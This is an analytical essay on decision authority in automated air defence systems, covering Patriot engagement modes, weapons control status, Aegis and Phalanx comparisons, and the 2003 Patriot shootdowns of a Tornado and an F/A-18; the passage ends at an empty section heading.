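# How much decision authority automated systems should hold when inputs are unfamiliar or degraded

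## The parts of an automated decision to fire

An air defence system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, and computers to identify each object and decide whether to shoot at it. In the American Patriot, a ground-based missile system that entered service in the mid-1980s, software can run the whole sequence from first radar contact to launch. Decision authority is what a system may do without a person's approval. It is hard to decide how much of it the software should have when the radar detects an object unlike anything the designers planned for.

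In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The software had labelled the jet a missile, but that left open whether such a label, with no reply to contradict it, should be enough to launch, and who should make the final decision.

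A crew in that position can make two errors: attack a friend, or let a real missile through. Reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other. Broader criteria for what counts as a missile catch more missiles but also more aircraft, and taking time to check lets a real missile get closer. Both dangers were present in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi tactical ballistic missiles (short-range missiles that follow a ballistic path) heading for areas that Patriot units were defending. The units engaged all nine, and none did any damage. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, which the military calls fratricide, killing three aircrew. Never firing would have prevented those deaths but let all nine missiles through.

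### The battery and the battalion

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the battery as the basic fighting unit. A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station, which is the only part with people in it during a fight. An officer and an enlisted operator sit there at two consoles, with a communications operator nearby. One console operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other's job is to make sure the battery does not shoot at friendly aircraft.

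Up to six batteries answer to a battalion control centre, the Information and Coordination Central, where a tactical director and an assistant work at a similar pair of consoles. The centre has no radar of its own and works from tracks, which are the system's running records of each detected object's position, speed, heading and assigned class. Its computer compares the batteries' tracks with one another and with those of neighbouring battalions and the brigade above, then sends the results back to the batteries. The work is divided as it is in the cabin. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, the tactical director and the batteries' control officers share one voice circuit for identification, and their assistants share another for engagements.

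### From first contact to launch

The 1987 manual breaks an engagement into nine steps. It covers a version of Patriot built to fight aircraft, and its settings are now out of date. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, dates the first upgrade against ballistic missiles to 1988. The Army's general manual on air and missile defence (U.S. Army, 2020) still gives the steps in much the same order.

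Detection begins with radar echoes. The antenna stays pointed in the direction of the expected attack and steers its beam electronically across an assigned sector. People control this step mostly in advance, by setting the lowest search angle to suit the terrain. During a fight they can exclude short or long ranges or switch to an alternative sector, but these changes can only reduce coverage.

Once the radar has a stable contact, the software opens a track and reports it to the battalion. If another unit is already following the same object, the battery also receives the object's identity and history. An operator can delete a track, though the radar will probably find the object again. At this stage, if an object seemed to be jamming the radar by repeating its signal, the 1987 software alerted the operator to inspect the trace and enter "jamming," "not jamming," or "don't know." If the operator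 entered "don't know," the software carried on as before and repeated the alert every minute. This is a small, early case of deferral, in which a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it.

Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The 1987 list has no separate step for it. By 2003 the software was comparing each object's flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply, with stored criteria for types of missile. The people who write those criteria, long before any battle, have the most power over this step. In Hawley's diagram of the Patriot decision cycle, the radar detects and classifies, and the crew then adds outside information and context. A crew can disbelieve the label, but needs other evidence, such as a wider picture of the airspace or knowledge of which missiles the enemy has.

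Identification determines whether the track is friendly, hostile or unknown. The 1987 software scored each track, adding points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracting them for hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited area. It updated the score every few seconds. Units chose among three fixed sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the same flight could be classified differently depending on the set. A valid reply to Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, overrode the score and marked the track a "true friend". The lack of a reply is ambiguous, because an enemy will not reply and neither will a friend with a broken transponder. Operators in the battery or at battalion could change the software's classification by pressing a switch. The U.S. Army nonetheless preferred automatic identification in 1987 because it considered it faster,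 more reliable and more consistent, provided that units set the criteria properly.

A rule applied before threat assessment limited which identities the software could fire on. Under "weapons hold," it engaged nothing automatically. Under "weapons tight," it could automatically engage hostile tracks, and under "weapons free," it could also engage unknown ones, meaning objects it could not identify. Higher headquarters directed the overall status, and operators entered it at the console.

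Threat assessment then put a time limit on the decision. For each place under its protection, the battery's computer worked out how long a launch would still be of use:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the place − flight time of the interceptor

If a target is 60 seconds away and the interceptor needs 25, the crew has 35 seconds to decide. When that margin reaches zero the crew must fire at once, and after that the target may arrive before the interceptor can reach it. The computer ranked targets mainly by the importance of what they threatened, moved urgent cases up within each rank, and re-sorted the list every second. Operators could switch protected places on and off, or request an engagement out of order.

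Authorisation turns a recommendation to fire into an order. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In both modes, the crew works under rules of engagement, which are orders that state when units may use force and who may authorise it.

After authorisation, the 1987 software ran a last set of checks. It dropped the engagement if a cease-fire order had arrived or if the track's identity had changed to friendly. It then chose a launcher and sent a final IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancelled the shot, and a valid reply in either of two other modes put it on hold. If the IFF equipment was unavailable, the software skipped the query and went on to launch. Holding fire until the query worked would have protected friendly aircraft, but it would also have prevented the battery from firing whenever its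 IFF equipment broke down.

According to Hawley's diagram, a person can still abort the missile in flight. In 1987, one way to do this was to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroyed every missile the battery had in the air. It also erased every track, leaving the crew unable to see what came next.

### Who can say no, and when

A human veto is a person's power to prevent or stop an action, and its forms differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. With consent before action, the system doesn't fire if the operator is distracted or undecided. With override during action, the missile launches unless someone intervenes. The 1987 software had a setting called operator override time, adjustable from 0 to 30 seconds, for the minimum time a target stayed on the list before an automatic launch. At 0, the crew could still object but had no guaranteed time to do so. With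 abort after launch, the operator has only the missile's flight time to intervene, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

A higher headquarters may also keep the authority to fire. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual uses "kill chain" for the linked commanders who can authorise an engagement. Army officers command the batteries, but an area air defence commander controls their fire and sets the rules of engagement for the theatre. That commander can delegate this authority, and the manual calls for delegating it to the lowest level possible. But after the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even for self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. A distant headquarters may know where the friendly aircraft are, but consulting it takes time and requires a working link. Someone has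 to decide beforehand what a battery may do when the link is down. In the Tornado case, the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

Hawley defines two common phrases for the person's position. People are "in the loop" when they keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. They are "on the loop" when the system runs by itself and they set its goals, monitor it and intervene if necessary. Consent belongs with the first arrangement and override with the second. The phrases fit single steps better than whole systems, though. A Patriot crew can be in the loop for firing and on the loop for identification, so that a person consents to firing at a target the software has already marked hostile. The value of that consent depends on whether the person has any evidence besides the software's marking.

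### Inputs outside the design

An off-distribution input is unlike those a system was designed for, trained on or tested on, including inputs degraded by a faulty sensor or missing data. Four kinds matter in air defence, and they cause errors at different steps in the decision to fire.

A new type of object causes trouble at classification because the stored criteria don't cover it. The software can only leave the object unknown or fit it into a class meant for something else. The Army built Patriot for the air threat of the 1980s "and beyond". By 2020 the Army's list of threats included hypersonic weapons and a growing array of drones and cruise missiles.

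A familiar object can also behave in a way that the criteria do not allow for. The Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were very broad, because they drew on many missiles from around the world. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, although the aircraft was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base.

Missing or faulty sensor data removes evidence or adds false evidence. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure. The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all the coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Any of these, had it worked, might have provided evidence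 against the label. In the second shootdown, the crew saw a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference.

Even when each object looks ordinary, the proportion of friendly to hostile objects may differ from what the system was designed for, which changes how likely a label is to be right. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. In a heavy attack, with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it would give 1,001 missile labels, and only one would be wrong. In the 2003 campaign, with about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, it would give 50 missile labels, 41 of them to friendly aircraft. Patriot's real error rate was far lower, with two aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties. But the Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot fire units together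 had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely failure to occur.

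## Engagement modes and what each one delegates

A Patriot crew controls the last step of an engagement with a switch set to either semi-automatic or automatic. The software does the same work in both positions until a target is ready to engage. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a manual for Patriot battalions and batteries, the computer then carries out the engagement in automatic mode but waits for an operator's order in semi-automatic mode.

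The crew keeps a veto in automatic mode, but has to use it in time. The 1997 console had three override buttons that applied to a single target. "Engage hold" blocked an automatic launch. "Cease fire" stopped the engagement but let any missile already in the air fly on, and "hold fire" also destroyed missiles on their way to the target. An operator could abort one shot without switching off the radar and losing every track. Operators could also fire at a target that the software had not chosen.

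In 1987 the U.S. Army described the choice between automatic and manual identification as separate from the choice of engagement mode, which gives four combinations. In principle, a unit could let the software launch but leave identification to people, so a battery with orders to fire only at hostile tracks would wait until an operator marked one as hostile. It could also let the software identify tracks and require a person to consent to the launch. The Army preferred automatic identification, so the second arrangement was probably more common.

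Operators followed their unit's standing procedures when selecting the engagement mode, so in most cases a commander had set the default before the crew saw any target.

### Logic from a nuclear missile shield

Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. One engineer's answer, retold decades later, is thin evidence, but it fits the jump in automation that Hawley describes between Patriot's two modes. He describes the semi-automatic mode as only slightly more automated than Hawk, the air defence missile that preceded Patriot, and the automatic mode as unlike anything in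 Hawk.

Once a person authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle mostly without human involvement. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and a missed warhead would have been so destructive that commanders could accept a high risk of firing at the wrong target. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly jets share the airspace with enemy threats and a misidentification can kill an allied crew.

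Hawley calls Patriot's logic in that setting "brittle", meaning that it could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The software applies fixed rules and produces a definite answer, even when the evidence is too poor to support one. Operators are then left to resolve ambiguous cases, "if they have the time and expertise to do so". That condition weakens the case for simply putting a person back in charge, because an operator with a few seconds and no information beyond the software's label is not much better placed to decide than the software.

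He also complains that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where an operator can influence the logic while it runs. This seems a little too strong. Operators could change a track's identity, block a launch against one target, or alter which places the battery was defending, and in 2003 commanders improvised another check by keeping launchers on standby. But most of these controls help only if someone has already noticed that a particular track looks wrong. None of them makes the software slow down or request an operator's help when its evidence is weak.

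Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode. The early studies that Hawley worked on supported the opposite view, at least for fighting aircraft, and when Patriot entered service the guidance to units was not to use automatic mode at all. The Army kept the mode because Safeguard had already supplied the logic and because a mostly automated defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The U.S. Army's 1987 description of the consoles is less strict and leaves the choice to unit procedures, but those procedures could have included the ban.

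### Automatic for missiles, consent for aircraft

The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's view. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Scuds, the crude ballistic missiles Iraq was firing. Despite his doubts about automatic mode, Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because the engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step. An aircraft detected 60 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres a second arrives in four minutes. A missile detected at the same distance and falling at 1,500 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds, and the interceptor's flight uses up part of that time.

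Anecdotal reports from the war also describe classification and identification problems in automatic mode that almost led to attacks on friendly forces. Hawley believes the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he urged the people developing the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but he says his warnings had no effect.

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual advises officers planning a battalion's defence against tactical ballistic missiles to use automatic mode for those targets. It explains that the designers meant the system to work that way, and that the operator has very little time to decide anything once the software has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

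The manual's term is "automatic TBM engagement mode" (TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile), and Hawley uses nearly the same words for the setting that batteries used in 2003. A battery could thus fire by itself at ballistic missiles and still wait for a person's consent before firing at aircraft. This division of labour makes sense because people are too slow to decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles, while aircraft are more likely to be friendly and leave more time to check.

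The software's classification determines which setting applies. If it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, no one has to consent to shooting at it. Having separate settings for aircraft and missiles therefore protects friendly aircraft from being mistaken for enemy aircraft, but does little to protect them from being mistaken for missiles.

The 1997 manual's advice on rules of engagement has the same weakness. For fast-moving offensives, it calls for clearly defined and widely distributed rules for enemy aircraft, because preventing fratricide must be a primary concern, but it describes the rules for enemy missiles as "less critical". An incoming ballistic missile is very unlikely to be friendly, but tracks can be mislabeled as missiles, and a crew facing a false missile track needs strict rules at least as much as a crew facing an unknown jet.

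The Army replaced this manual with FM 3-01.85, which the public inventory *Army Field Manuals* dates to 13 May 2002, ten months before the invasion of Iraq. The new manual's chapter *Force-Projection Operations* covers moving units into a theatre and does not discuss engagement modes. Reports of what units did are better evidence for 2003. Hawley reports that the batteries involved in the second shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, as the 1997 manual had recommended, so the practice had continued, whatever the new manual said about it.

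Much of the detail has never been public. The 1997 manual refers readers to a classified companion for Patriot's capabilities and planning data, and the Army does not publish the mode settings its batteries use today. Its general air defence manual of 2020 describes the engagement process and the chain of authority, but readers cannot work out from it what a given battery would do if its crew did nothing.

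### Free, tight and hold

The mode determines who has to act for a missile to launch, while the weapons control status determines which tracks are permissible targets. The status binds people as well as software. An operator in semi-automatic mode under weapons tight has no general permission to fire at an unknown track, even though the system would let them launch. Under weapons hold, the U.S. Army's 1997 definition lets a crew fire only to defend itself or when it receives a formal order. Under weapons tight, a person or the software has to find evidence that an object is hostile before it becomes a permissible target. Weapons free makes any object a permissible target unless there is positive evidence that it is friendly, which is dangerous for a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

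Self-defence appears to be allowed under every weapons control status. The definition of weapons hold explicitly allows it. The definition of weapons tight doesn't mention it, but weapons tight is the less strict order, so it would be strange if it barred a battery from defending itself when weapons hold does not. The 1997 manual also lists self-defence criteria separately from the statuses among the controls that the air commander sets. Standing US rules of engagement likewise leave commanders the right to defend their own units.

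Weapons tight protects an unidentified aircraft only while the software classifies it as an aircraft. A battery tracking an unknown aircraft under weapons tight may not fire at it. The software may then reclassify the track as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar, even though the object has still not answered the IFF query and there is no new evidence of who owns it. Because such a missile would be an attack on the battery, the self-defence criteria can now permit a launch. The rules in the Tornado case allowed the battery to fire on this basis.

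How much a headquarters can do about such a case depends on the method of control. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters authorises engagements. Under decentralised control, the battery engages within its orders while a data link keeps the battalion informed. The 1997 console also had settings for independent operation, with only a voice link to higher authority, and autonomous operation, with no communications. "Autonomous" here means that the battery is cut off from its headquarters, and its crew may still be approving every shot in semi-automatic mode.

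The U.S. Army expected tight central control whenever friendly air forces dominated the sky, to avoid fratricide. It also recognised that no headquarters could direct every engagement in a large battle, and recommended "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to prevent prohibited engagements. As in automatic mode, the battery goes ahead unless someone intervenes, but here that someone is at headquarters. A battery in automatic mode under this kind of management could therefore fire without anyone, in the cabin or above it, having decided to engage that particular target.

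Silence from headquarters may also mean that the link is failing. In the Patriot version the U.S. Army described in 1987, a lamp showed green when the other end of the link acknowledged at least 90 per cent of data messages, amber between 50 and 90 per cent, and red below 50. A crew with an amber light was still connected but could not assume that every warning would get through. If jamming or a move put the battalion centre out of action, batteries could exchange tracks directly, which restored part of the wider air picture but not the battalion's supervision.

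A unit may even begin a campaign this way. The 2002 chapter *Force-Projection Operations* describes a minimum package for the first hours of a conflict: a control station, a radar, two launchers, and enough supplies and people for 15 days. The package does not include a battalion control centre. The unit might still be able to reach another headquarters, but planners who send it first accept that it may have to make decisions with less help than a full battalion would give it.

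### Aegis and Phalanx

The US Navy hands over the decision to fire more selectively. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, links a long-range radar to the ship's missiles and other weapons. Commanders control its automation through doctrine statements, stored rules that define which tracks the system may engage and how much human involvement each engagement needs. A statement can refer to a track's position, speed, height, course and identity, and the crew can switch statements on and off as the situation changes.

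A hypothetical statement permits automatic fire at any unidentified track within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, closing on the ship, and moving faster than 250 metres a second. A sea-skimming missile would meet all four conditions. A friendly helicopter with a broken transponder would be too slow to meet the speed condition, so the system would leave the decision to a person. Patriot's settings apply to whole classes of target, so its crew has much less room to draw such distinctions.

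This helps only as far as the measurements are right and the people who wrote the statement thought of the relevant cases. A false track can have a false speed and height that satisfy every condition. A damaged friendly jet coming in low and fast might satisfy them too. The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, so outsiders cannot judge how narrow they are.

Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic setting it searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result without help. In its manual setting an operator has to give the order to fire. Phalanx assesses an object mainly by its motion, including its speed and whether it is heading for the ship, and does not use IFF.

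Phalanx applies a cruder test than Patriot, but it holds less authority in one important way. Its gun reaches only a couple of kilometres, so a friendly aircraft is at risk only when very close to the ship, and the ship's crew can hold fire when they expect one. A Patriot battery can hit aircraft tens of kilometres away, many of whose crews don't know the battery is there. Phalanx's short range also leaves its operators almost no time to intervene, so their useful decision is whether to switch on the automatic setting.

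### One unanswered query

Suppose an object approaches a place that a Patriot battery defends and does not answer an IFF query. The battery has missiles ready, no one sends a cease-fire order, and no one touches the console. The table applies the 1987 rules for automatic fire and the 1997 engagement settings to this case, and includes the two naval systems for comparison.

| Setting | What the software makes of the object | Outcome if nobody acts |
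|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic, any status | Unknown aircraft | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic, weapons hold | Unknown aircraft | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic, weapons tight | Unknown aircraft | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic, weapons tight | Hostile aircraft, because of other signs | Launch |
| Patriot, automatic, weapons free | Unknown aircraft | Launch |
| Patriot, automatic for ballistic missiles only, weapons tight | Ballistic missile | Launch |
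| Aegis, with an automatic doctrine statement active | Unknown track | Launch only if the track meets every condition |
| Phalanx, automatic | An object in range, with no identity | Fires if the motion fits |

The object is silent in every row, and the outcome depends on the settings and on what else the software concludes. In the fourth row, a few hostile signs, such as entering a prohibited area, are enough to cause a launch despite a safe default. The sixth row is the most troubling for a friendly pilot. The crew has kept aircraft in semi-automatic mode and is under orders to fire only at hostile targets, but a single wrong classification defeats both precautions.

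Semi-automatic mode also carries a risk. If the object in the first row is really a missile that the software has failed to recognise, doing nothing lets it through. A final IFF query does not protect a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder in any of the rows that end in a Patriot launch.

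## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

The public evidence about these incidents is uneven. A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry examined the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and the Ministry of Defence summarised its findings in May 2004. For the F/A-18, US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war, released only a short summary in December 2004. The Army classified its own boards' reports. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says his team read documents from those boards in 2004 and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, then the Army's air defence centre, so he probably knew more than he could publish. The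 most detailed description of the F/A-18 shootdown is in Robert Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004). Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion involved, but he left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources to describe it.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. The aircraft was 16 miles from the base, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend. Both men died instantly, and neither had tried to eject.

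The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. An anti-radiation missile dives towards the radar it is attacking, and a jet descending near a battery can follow a roughly similar path. The software's criteria were loose enough to accept the Tornado's path as a missile's. When the missile symbol appeared, the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its encrypted query went unanswered. The track had now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence.

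The Board listed eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence sets out one by one.

| Contributory factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement for such missiles | They were not robust enough to keep a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft with the wrong label |
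| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | Without its own communications equipment, the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the unencrypted Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that its crew did not know about |
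| Routing and airspace control | The aircraft might have taken a different route if planners had allowed for the batteries' positions and arcs of fire |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

All eight were in place before the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen.

The IFF fault may have lasted for hours. The ground crew tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British unit with Rapier air defence missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, made no report on this one and logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission, even though the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, and a crew who thought their transponder was working had no reason to use the procedures for flying home with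 a dead one. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that a control authority query every aircraft after take-off and get a reply, so that the absence of a fault report would no longer be taken to mean that the transponder was working.

The Board concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But it also thought a power supply failure best explained why the Tornado's transponder did not respond, and a failure that shut down the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. The Ministry of Defence does not discuss whether Mode 1 could have kept working despite the fault, so the codes might have saved the aircraft or made no difference.

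The evidence that the missing communications equipment contributed is stronger. The Board believed that the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a better picture of the airspace. The jet was one of a pair and was following the published procedure for returning to its base, which would have helped anyone who could see this to identify it. The lack of voice and data links may also have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

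Central Command gave a narrower explanation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the system misidentified the aircraft because its IFF had failed, and that the crew followed existing procedures and rules. On the same day Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and named the Patriot criteria and rules of engagement alongside the IFF failure. The British account explains more, because criteria and rules that permit firing on an aircraft when it does not answer an IFF query endanger every aircraft with a broken transponder. The Army had reason to expect such faults, since a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) rated electronic means of positively identifying airborne objects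 as having "low reliability".

The coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher in 2006, calling the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticising the decision to place an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* reports that he blamed "glaring failures" for the aircraft being labelled a missile. He also found the battery's crew inadequately trained. The Board had called them fully trained, though for generic threats, so the two may disagree mainly about what counts as adequate training.

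### A minute or less than ten seconds

The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado. Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than 10 seconds. He uses the case as an example of how little time crews have to decide against ballistic missiles, although he also records that the software had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. Both sources had access to evidence from the official investigations, but neither explains when the decision period began or ended, so there is no good way to reconcile the figures.

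The difference matters because the Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The Board gives no figure for how long that would have taken. In a minute, the crew might have seen the classification change or used the radio relay to ask whether anyone else saw a missile, but they would have had little chance of doing either in less than 10 seconds.

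The decision to launch was a person's last practical chance to save the Tornado. The crew knew that the software had labelled the object an incoming missile, that the object had not answered the query, and that their rules allowed them to fire. They lacked the wider air picture that might have contradicted the label, and they had no assurance that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Since aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles, a real one was unlikely, but this was much clearer afterwards than on the third night.

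The crew may not have actively consented to the shot. The Ministry of Defence writes that they "launched the missile", which sounds like consent, but it does not give the engagement mode. Hawley writes that a later change allowed batteries to "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that at least some were already using it. If this battery was in automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles, its crew may only have failed to stop a launch that the software had begun. They could still have aborted the missile in flight, but no account mentions new evidence in those seconds that would have given them a reason to.

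Besides firing or waiting, the crew could in principle have shut down the battery's radar, since an anti-radiation missile needs a radar signal to follow. This might not have worked, because some missiles remember where the signal came from, and it would have stopped the battery from defending anyone else. The Ministry of Defence does not discuss whether the crew considered this.

### The F-16 that fired on a battery

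On 24 March a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News carried Central Command's account the next day. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates the incident to 25 March but later places it nine days before the loss of the F/A-18, which implies 24 March.

It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for launching a missile, while Central Command mentioned only the lock. A pilot cannot tell from a lock alone whether a launch will follow.

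Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports the Air Force's position that the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have taken it for an Iraqi radar and "did the right thing". Another pilot complained that Patriot crews had been locking on to pilots regularly, and said there was now one radar fewer to do it.

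The pilot was the last person who could have prevented this attack. He knew that a radar was targeting him and, if the Air Force is right, did not know whose it was. He could have found out, though more slowly, by calling AWACS, the airborne radar aircraft. Other pilots in the same position had done this and asked the AWACS crew to get the battery to break its lock. None of these accounts mentions whether the F-16 pilot tried this or had time to.

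He was in much the same position as the crew that had shot down the Tornado the night before. A sensor indicated a threat, the other side had not identified itself, and waiting seemed dangerous. Here a person interpreted the warning and still attacked an ally. The incident also shows that Patriot crews had reason to fear anti-radiation missiles, although the only one that hit a battery in these accounts was American.

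CBS News reports that the missile hit the battery where Riggs was working. Riggs describes following Echo Battery towards Najaf, and by his account it shot down the F/A-18 nine days after the missile hit. The two were probably the same battery, though neither source states this explicitly.

### Launchers on standby

Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode. The software could still detect an object, classify it and select it for engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

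This compromise seemed reasonable because the software could still do nearly all the work of engaging a ballistic missile in advance. But the effect of readying a launcher now depended on the engagement mode. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must still give a separate order to fire, whereas in automatic mode, readying the launcher fires the missile if a target is already selected. The safeguard therefore depended on everyone remembering the mode while they believed a missile was heading toward them.

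It also depended on the second look turning up something new. By then, some Patriot units knew that their screens could show missiles that were not there. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when soldiers saw the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Some said they had never seen such false tracks before Kuwait. An officer was writing daily reports about the tracks, which he said went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for practice.

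A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war. An internal Army report, which the Army accidentally posted online, found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that doing so could have minimised the problem. CBS News quotes another Army report of spurious ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater", and adds that the computers usually corrected these errors themselves. Often, then, a crew needed only to wait a little, which fits the Board's finding about the Tornado.

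The warnings did not reach pilots either. Dennis White, the father of the F/A-18 pilot, told Riggs that nobody had warned coalition aircrews that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. The only warning his son mentioned was that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement in response to the false tracks. He writes that Patriot units were on "weapons free", which he says meant they could launch without higher approval. Army manuals define the term differently, so it is hard to tell which permission the battalion had.

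### The loss of Nathan White's F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was one of two F/A-18 pilots returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. Garamone reported in *Coalition land forces approaching Baghdad* that military officials put his loss at about 3.45 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 April, around midnight in Iraq. The Patriot batteries below were protecting the 3rd Infantry Division on its way to Baghdad. Before the war, Riggs was present when the battalion heard intelligence predictions of heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in this area, so its soldiers had reason to expect a real missile.

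The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. As the reports reinforced one another, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

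Agreement of this kind is strong evidence only if the observers' errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 10,000 observations, for unrelated reasons. Both will show one at the same time only once in 100 million observations. If the same interference or software flaw misleads both, they may agree falsely as often as once in 10,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence. Patriot units also exchange tracks, so a battery's report can depend partly on what its neighbour has already sent. Central Command did not explain why the batteries erred, so it left open how independent their reports were.

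Hawley gives a different account, in which the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's control centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or in the rush did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

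### What the order meant

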